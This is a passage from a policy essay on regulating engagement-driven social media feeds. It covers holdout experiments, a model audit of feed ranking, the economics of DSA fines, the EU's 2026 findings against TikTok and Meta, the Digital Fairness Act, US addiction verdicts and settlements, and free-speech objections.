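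They would also require every platform to run holdout experiments of at least 12 months. Each year, the company would freeze the feed for a new random group of users while everyone else got that year's changes. The only exceptions would be changes that prevent direct harm, such as ones that reduce the promotion of eating disorders. The company would have to compare, at a minimum:

- how many users in each group were still active daily after one month, six months and a year
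- what users said about their experiences
- measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being or conflict.

It would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check the experiment, including whether staff still retrain the models that serve the frozen group. If they stop, that group's feed will deteriorate, and the year's changes will look like a great improvement.

Moehring and colleagues say that the group should be large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. For a share near 50%, and with a much larger comparison group, this takes about

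n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 20,000 users

On a platform with 45 million users, a group of about 20,000 people is fewer than one in 2,000. Surveys need a larger group because many people don't answer. If one in twenty responds, getting 20,000 answers requires a group of about 400,000, which is still under 1% of users.

A yearly holdout compares this year's feed with last year's, so if both rank by watch time, it can't show whether another objective would serve users better. It also combines the effects of all the year's changes. If faster loading raises satisfaction by three points and a new ranking lowers it by two, the company can publish a gain of one point. The holdout would still reveal when a year's changes left users worse off overall, which companies can now keep private.

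Much of this could happen under existing EU law. In a guide for European policymakers, Moehring and colleagues suggest treating inputs and weights as the "main parameters" that Article 27 already requires platforms to explain. Holdouts could provide evidence about systemic risk, and the yearly auditors could check them. These are proposed readings of the law, and the second-round audits show that auditors currently accept much less.

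### A model audit

If a company claims that its feed rewards users' considered judgment, auditors with full access could test the claim as follows. The pass marks are illustrative, but auditors should set their own before seeing any results.

| Question | Evidence to request | Test | Pass mark | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do survey answers change the order? | Weights and scores for 10,000 past feeds | Remove the survey term and rank again | At least two of the top ten items change in a typical feed | A large weight on a prediction that hardly varies |
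| Are the survey predictions any good? | Real answers that the company kept out of training | Compare them with the predictions | They beat predictions made from watch time alone | A new survey question after poor results |
| Which side wins a conflict? | Every ranking test from the past year, including abandoned ones | Find tests where minutes and ratings moved in opposite directions | Ratings win at least half the time | Tests that ended before the survey answers arrived |
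| Would another formula serve users better? | A 12-month experiment with a much higher survey weight | Compare ratings, regret and retention | Users of the new formula end up no better off | A neglected comparison group |

Removing the survey term would show whether it affects the ranking. In the two-video example, A would stay on top without it, because the predictions of survey answers were too weak to change the order even when minutes and survey answers had equal weights.

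Auditors can use past tests to see how the company chooses between watch time and users' ratings. Suppose the two moved in opposite directions in 80 tests. In 50 of them, the change raised watch time and lowered ratings, and the company launched 40. In the other 30, the change raised ratings and lowered watch time, and the company launched three. The company chose higher ratings over more watch time in only 13 of the 80 tests, by rejecting ten changes and launching three. Auditors should also look at the size of each effect, since a company can reasonably refuse to give up 5% of its watch time for a barely measurable rise in ratings.

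The year-long experiment would take the most time and money, but it is the most direct test. If giving surveys much more weight leaves people clearly more satisfied, with less regret and no increase in quitting, the current feed is leaving out things they value. The drop in that group's watch time would show what the company gains by leaving those things out. As in any holdout, the auditors would have to follow up with the people who quit.

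A company might behave well only while auditors are watching, so auditors should pick past dates at random and request the records for those days, when it is too late for the company to prepare. They could also recruit a few hundred users to record their own feeds throughout the year, and check the company's records against those recordings. Test accounts running all year would help reveal sudden changes before an audit.

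This audit covers only considered judgment. Accuracy and judgment quality would need separate tests.

### Secrets, fees and the missing standard

Companies can object that their weights are trade secrets. As a compromise, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish only the quartile each weight falls in. This would hide large differences between weights. In a formula with eight terms, a weight of 10 on watch time and a weight of 1 on survey answers could both be in the top quartile.

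The size of a weight also depends on the units of the prediction it multiplies. A weight of 1 on minutes has the same effect as a weight of 1/60 on seconds, so a company could move watch time to a lower quarter of the weights by switching to seconds, without changing the order of any videos. Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing weights meaningfully is difficult. A better figure to disclose would be the weight multiplied by how much the prediction typically varies between items.

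Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold weights from auditors than from the public. The DSA already entitles auditors to all relevant data and lets companies remove sensitive details from the published audit report. An auditor could report, without revealing any weights, that survey answers changed two of the top ten items.

The objection that companies pay their own auditors is harder to answer. Auditors want to keep their clients, and X has shown how easily a client can leave. Requiring companies to rotate auditors wouldn't solve this if they still chose the next one. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded auditing bodies as an alternative that has had little attention. Regulators could also assign the auditors and bill the platforms. University researchers have no client to please, but they depend on access that platforms can make difficult to get.

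More auditing could also just produce more paperwork. Chapman wants common definitions and minimum standards of evidence, which would at least make reports comparable. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their feeds. Engineers could also tune a feed to pass a fixed test, an example of Goodhart's law. To make this harder, auditors could publish the questions and pass marks but keep the dates, test accounts and headlines secret.

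There is no legal standard for auditing the quality of users' judgment. The DSA doesn't specify how well informed a platform's users should be, so if an auditor found that a feed had made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, the auditor couldn't call that alone a breach. It might count as evidence of a risk to public health or civic debate, but the first auditors mostly checked how companies had assessed such risks without questioning their conclusions.

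The law could fill this gap by requiring platforms to measure and publish how accurate their users' beliefs are. Each platform would randomly assign users to different feeds, test them on headlines chosen by an independent body, and report the shares of true and false claims that each group believed. Auditors would check that the company had run the test honestly, without having to decide how well informed users should be. A legal minimum for accuracy would be a bad alternative, because a government would have to choose the facts and a company could raise its score by excluding poorly informed people.

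## Legal duties, fines and lawsuits

A company can ignore a poor audit result unless it leads to a penalty. Regulators can fine the company, and courts can order it to compensate people it has harmed or to change its design. But a company that cares only about money will keep a profitable design unless doing so costs more than the design earns.

### When a fine costs less than the feature earns

The DSA lets the European Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Suppose a feature such as autoplay adds 1% to revenue each year, and regulators need three years to reach a decision. If the company sees a 25% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is 0.25 × 6%, or 1.5% of a year's revenue. Over the same three years, the feature earns 3%, so the company keeps it. In general, a fine deters only if

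p × f > g × t

where p is the chance of a fine, f is its size, g is what the feature adds each year and t is the number of years before the fine. With these numbers, p would have to be above 50%.

This example assumes that the company uses one design everywhere. The Commission bases the fine on worldwide revenue, but the company has to change its design only in the EU. If EU users bring in a fifth of its revenue and it can run a separate EU version, keeping the feature there for three years earns only 0.6% of a year's worldwide revenue.

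| | Gain over three years | Expected cost of a 6% fine | Expected cost of a 1% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design worldwide | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Separate European design | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.25% |

The company would remove the feature only if it could treat Europe separately and expected a fine above 2.4%. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tama Leaver of Curtin University, who thinks countries will almost inevitably get quite different versions of platforms. The legal researcher Cecilia Isola is less certain, partly because US states are also pursuing TikTok over addictive design.

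TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine of 6% at about $11 billion. An actual fine could be lower, because it has to be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the offense, according to a Commission notice reprinted by IT-Online.

Defying a final decision is much more expensive. The DSA allows further penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day a company fails to comply, and a feature that adds 1% to revenue could not cover a penalty of that size. A company therefore gains mainly from delay before a final decision. The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024, and 33 months later it had issued only preliminary findings on the design of the feed. Over that time, a feature that added 1% to annual revenue would have earned 2.75% of a year's revenue.

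### The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta

In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case before the company has formally answered it. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. The company can then challenge the decision in court.

In 2026, the Commission issued three preliminary findings on addictive or repetitive design. They are based on the duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA to assess and reduce systemic risks.

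| Finding | Design in question | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender system |
| Facebook and Instagram, July | Infinite scroll and autoplay | Remove the addictive features |
| TikTok, November | Repeated recommendation of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image | Give users' stated wishes more weight than viewing time |

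In February, the European Commission said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that parental controls may not work well because they take time and skill to set up. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

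In July, the Commission applied similar reasoning to Meta. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission found that the company had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's.

The November case goes further because it concerns what the feed rewards. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that watching hundreds of these videos in a row can hurt someone who is already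 struggling, even if a single one may be harmless.

The Commission also found TikTok's remedies ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm to test these controls. This helps enforcement because a regulator can show that a control fails without first winning a dispute over trade secrets. The officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, although TikTok has a right to examine the evidence.

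TikTok had already acknowledged in its risk assessment that repeated viewing could harm people even when each video followed the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok rated a broad group of "online engagement risks" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard breaks up runs of similar videos that are permitted but potentially harmful. But TikTok based the lower rating partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed, which doesn't measure whether users still see repeated permitted videos on a topic such as dieting.

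TikTok called the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. That case and the February one were both still open in mid-November. Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, argues that enforcement is slow because the DSA relies on companies' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. This would shorten the delay that makes a fine cheap, but regulators would have to know in advance which designs are safe, and the evidence on several features is thin.

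### What it would mean to stop using viewing time

Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's examples of changes TikTok could make include no longer using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations.

TikTok could stop trying to maximize watch time but still use it as a clue to what people value. Or it could stop using watch time altogether, which would be easier for a regulator to check but could make the feed worse at following users' judgment. Models that predict survey answers, such as Meta's, rely heavily on behavior, and very few people use controls. Without watch time, TikTok would have little information about someone who never likes a video or answers a survey. It might fall back on what is popular with everyone, or on likes, which come mostly from an active minority.

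A narrower rule would require platforms to follow a user's stated wishes over their viewing time whenever the two conflict. If a user asked for fewer videos about weight loss and then lingered on one, the feed would still have to show fewer. A regulator could check this with the paired test accounts described in the previous section.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could make the rule very weak. In the two-video example, with correct predictions, a platform could add users' survey answers to its formula with a weight of 0.4 and still rank the less satisfying video A first. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring platforms to show that the other signals change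 what children see.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, on November 11, 2026. The act would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and cover streaming services, shops and games as well as social platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). It would therefore apply to Netflix's autoplay as well as TikTok's.

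Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision" under Article 3(3). Consumer law already restricts practices that distort such decisions. The clarification would make it easier to argue that a company had treated people unfairly by manipulating them into watching for another hour, even if they bought nothing.

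Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it largely requires companies to provide an off switch, so the features could stay on until the user turned them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The proposal is stricter about games, where companies would have to disable paid virtual currencies by default for minors.

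Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested and profit from. The article compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law behind them. The earlier arithmetic on autoplay supports this, since few people look for a switch and turning autoplay off by default would probably reduce viewing much more than offering one.

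The Commission has a point about consumers' experience, since about half the people who turned off autoplay in the Netflix experiment planned to turn it back on. But if autoplay were off by default, they could turn it on with one press. The worry about business models is an odd reason to reject the change, because a measure against compulsive use that cost companies nothing would probably not reduce such use much. Public support for the stricter option is harder to judge, because the 58% who favored opt-in in the Commission's consultation are a share of only those respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design.

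The proposal would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and Article 29 would ban interface design that undermines compliance. A company that hid the switch or kept asking users to turn autoplay back on could break these rules. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide revenue for some infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

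### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly sued over the design of platforms, because federal law shields companies from most claims over what their users post. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

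One $6 million verdict is too small to make a company change its feed. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Poke on the Wrist*, calculates that Meta takes in $17.1 billion about every 26 days, so $6 million is about 13 minutes of revenue. The threat comes from the number of possible plaintiffs, since ten thousand similar awards would total $60 billion, or about three months of Meta's revenue.

State governments have won much more. On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay over a decade, at about 0.7% of its current annual revenue each year. Meta had said that the states were seeking as much as $1.4 trillion. Siegler notes that Meta's market value rose by about $50 billion on the news. Investors had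 evidently feared something worse, so the rise doesn't prove that the settlement was harmless to Meta.

The design changes may matter more than the money. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
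- the option of a feed that isn't personalized.

Teenagers can dismiss TikTok's reminder but not the two-hour limit. The limit could also change what Meta gains from its ranking. If a teenager would otherwise watch for three hours, the limit caps viewing at two, so a more tempting feed earns Meta nothing extra unless it also keeps the teenager from quitting. Meta would then have nearly the same incentive as a subscription service, although it could still show more ads per minute. For a teenager who watches for 40 minutes, Meta's incentive wouldn't change.

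Meta also tried to get its competitors to accept similar terms. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Meta will withhold about $5 billion of its payment until YouTube and TikTok do so and each pay about the same amount. TikTok then made a comparable deal with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026).

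A reasonable argument for such terms is that a company that restrains itself alone may mostly help its competitors. Instagram users who got a chronological feed in 2020 spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Keller objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose its chosen rules on other companies. Meta would choose rules that suit itself, and the states have a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, not to ask whether different rules would protect children better.

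### The free-speech objection

In 2024, California and New York passed laws against giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. Opponents of such laws argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech, much like editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that platforms arrange by their own content standards. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also protected.

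In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's restriction on feeds, partly because whether a feed counts as speech depends on how its software works. The companies' argument that feeds are speech may therefore be weakest for the feeds critics most dislike, those that maximize time spent without regard to content. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

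Users have rights too. A daily limit or night block cuts off everything on the service, including news and, for a teenager who is ill, messages from others with the same illness. Adults may also have to prove their age to avoid limits meant for children, which makes anonymous reading harder. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics of the Meta settlement believe a court would have struck down several of its terms if a legislature had imposed them. Meta agreed to the terms, but it wasn't negotiating freely because it faced a possible trillion-dollar penalty, and the users who lose access weren't party to the deal.

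Supporters reply that these laws restrict how platforms deliver speech, not its content. A rule against notifications at 3 a.m. applies equally to a football score and a political speech. This is a strong defense of rules on autoplay, scrolling and notifications, but a weaker one of the EU's November case, even though officials stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything. A regulator that objects to repeated videos about sadness but not to repeated piano lessons is judging videos by their subject, and some people watch videos about depression because the videos help them. Limiting repetition of every subject would avoid this problem but spoil the feed for people learning the piano. Letting users decide which subjects to see less often seems the best compromise, as long as platforms follow their choices.

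The state laws could also block better feeds because they restrict feeds that use information about the user, whatever those feeds are designed to achieve. A feed that used a teenager's data to predict which videos they would call worthwhile could therefore need a parent's consent, while one that showed every teenager the country's most-watched videos might not.

### Whether heavy use is addiction

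The Commission says that constant rewards from new content can shift the brain into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead to compulsive behavior. But neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5-TR, the two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis, lists social media addiction as a disorder, although ICD-11 does list gaming disorder. Clinicians usually look for signs of addiction such as failed attempts to stop and serious damage to someone's life, and many people who use an app for hours show neither. Carolina Are of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers are now testing whether "addictive" is the correct term.

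Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Unhappy teenagers may seek out sad videos and stay up late watching them, which would link heavy use to distress even if the feed had no effect. Calling a habit an addiction might also discourage people from trying to change it.

But studies that find little or no average effect can miss serious harm to a small share of users. If a design left 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, it would harm two million people on a service with 100 million users, but the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier, detecting that drop would take about 40,000 people in each group, more than most university studies could recruit.

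TikTok may have better evidence. According to Martin, an internal review first reported by Bloomberg found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death can't show what the feed caused, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show whether the repetition made people worse off. The case also shows why the yearly holdouts proposed in *Better Feeds* would exempt changes that prevent direct harm.

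The law doesn't always require proof that users are clinically addicted. The DSA requires platforms to reduce risks to well-being, and a design can create those risks without causing addiction. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users are worse off simply because each item tempts them into the next. Regulators would have a stronger case if they described and measured use that people regret or can't easily stop, instead of relying on the word "addictive".

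### Why the law seldom reaches accuracy

Most of these measures limit time, notifications or particular features, and the strongest protect only minors. A platform could obey a night block, let users turn off autoplay, and still rank videos by expected watch time during the rest of the day. The November finding comes closest to protecting users' considered judgment, because it would make TikTok give more weight to what they say they want. But a user who asked such a feed for more videos about a miracle cure would get them even if the cure didn't work.

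European regulators could try to use the DSA against a feed that spreads falsehoods, since the systemic risks it covers include harm to public health and civic debate. This case would be harder to prove than the one against TikTok. Investigators can count how many similar videos an account receives, but they would have to test users' beliefs to show that a feed misinforms people. Choosing which claims to test would expose them to the accusation that the government was deciding what is true.

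In the United States, this objection would be even stronger. A feed that ranks posts by accuracy applies a standard for content, so it is much more clearly the company's own speech than a feed that ranks them only by watch time. Legal protection for speech would therefore make it very hard for the government to order a company to rank posts by accuracy, and hard to stop a company that chose to.
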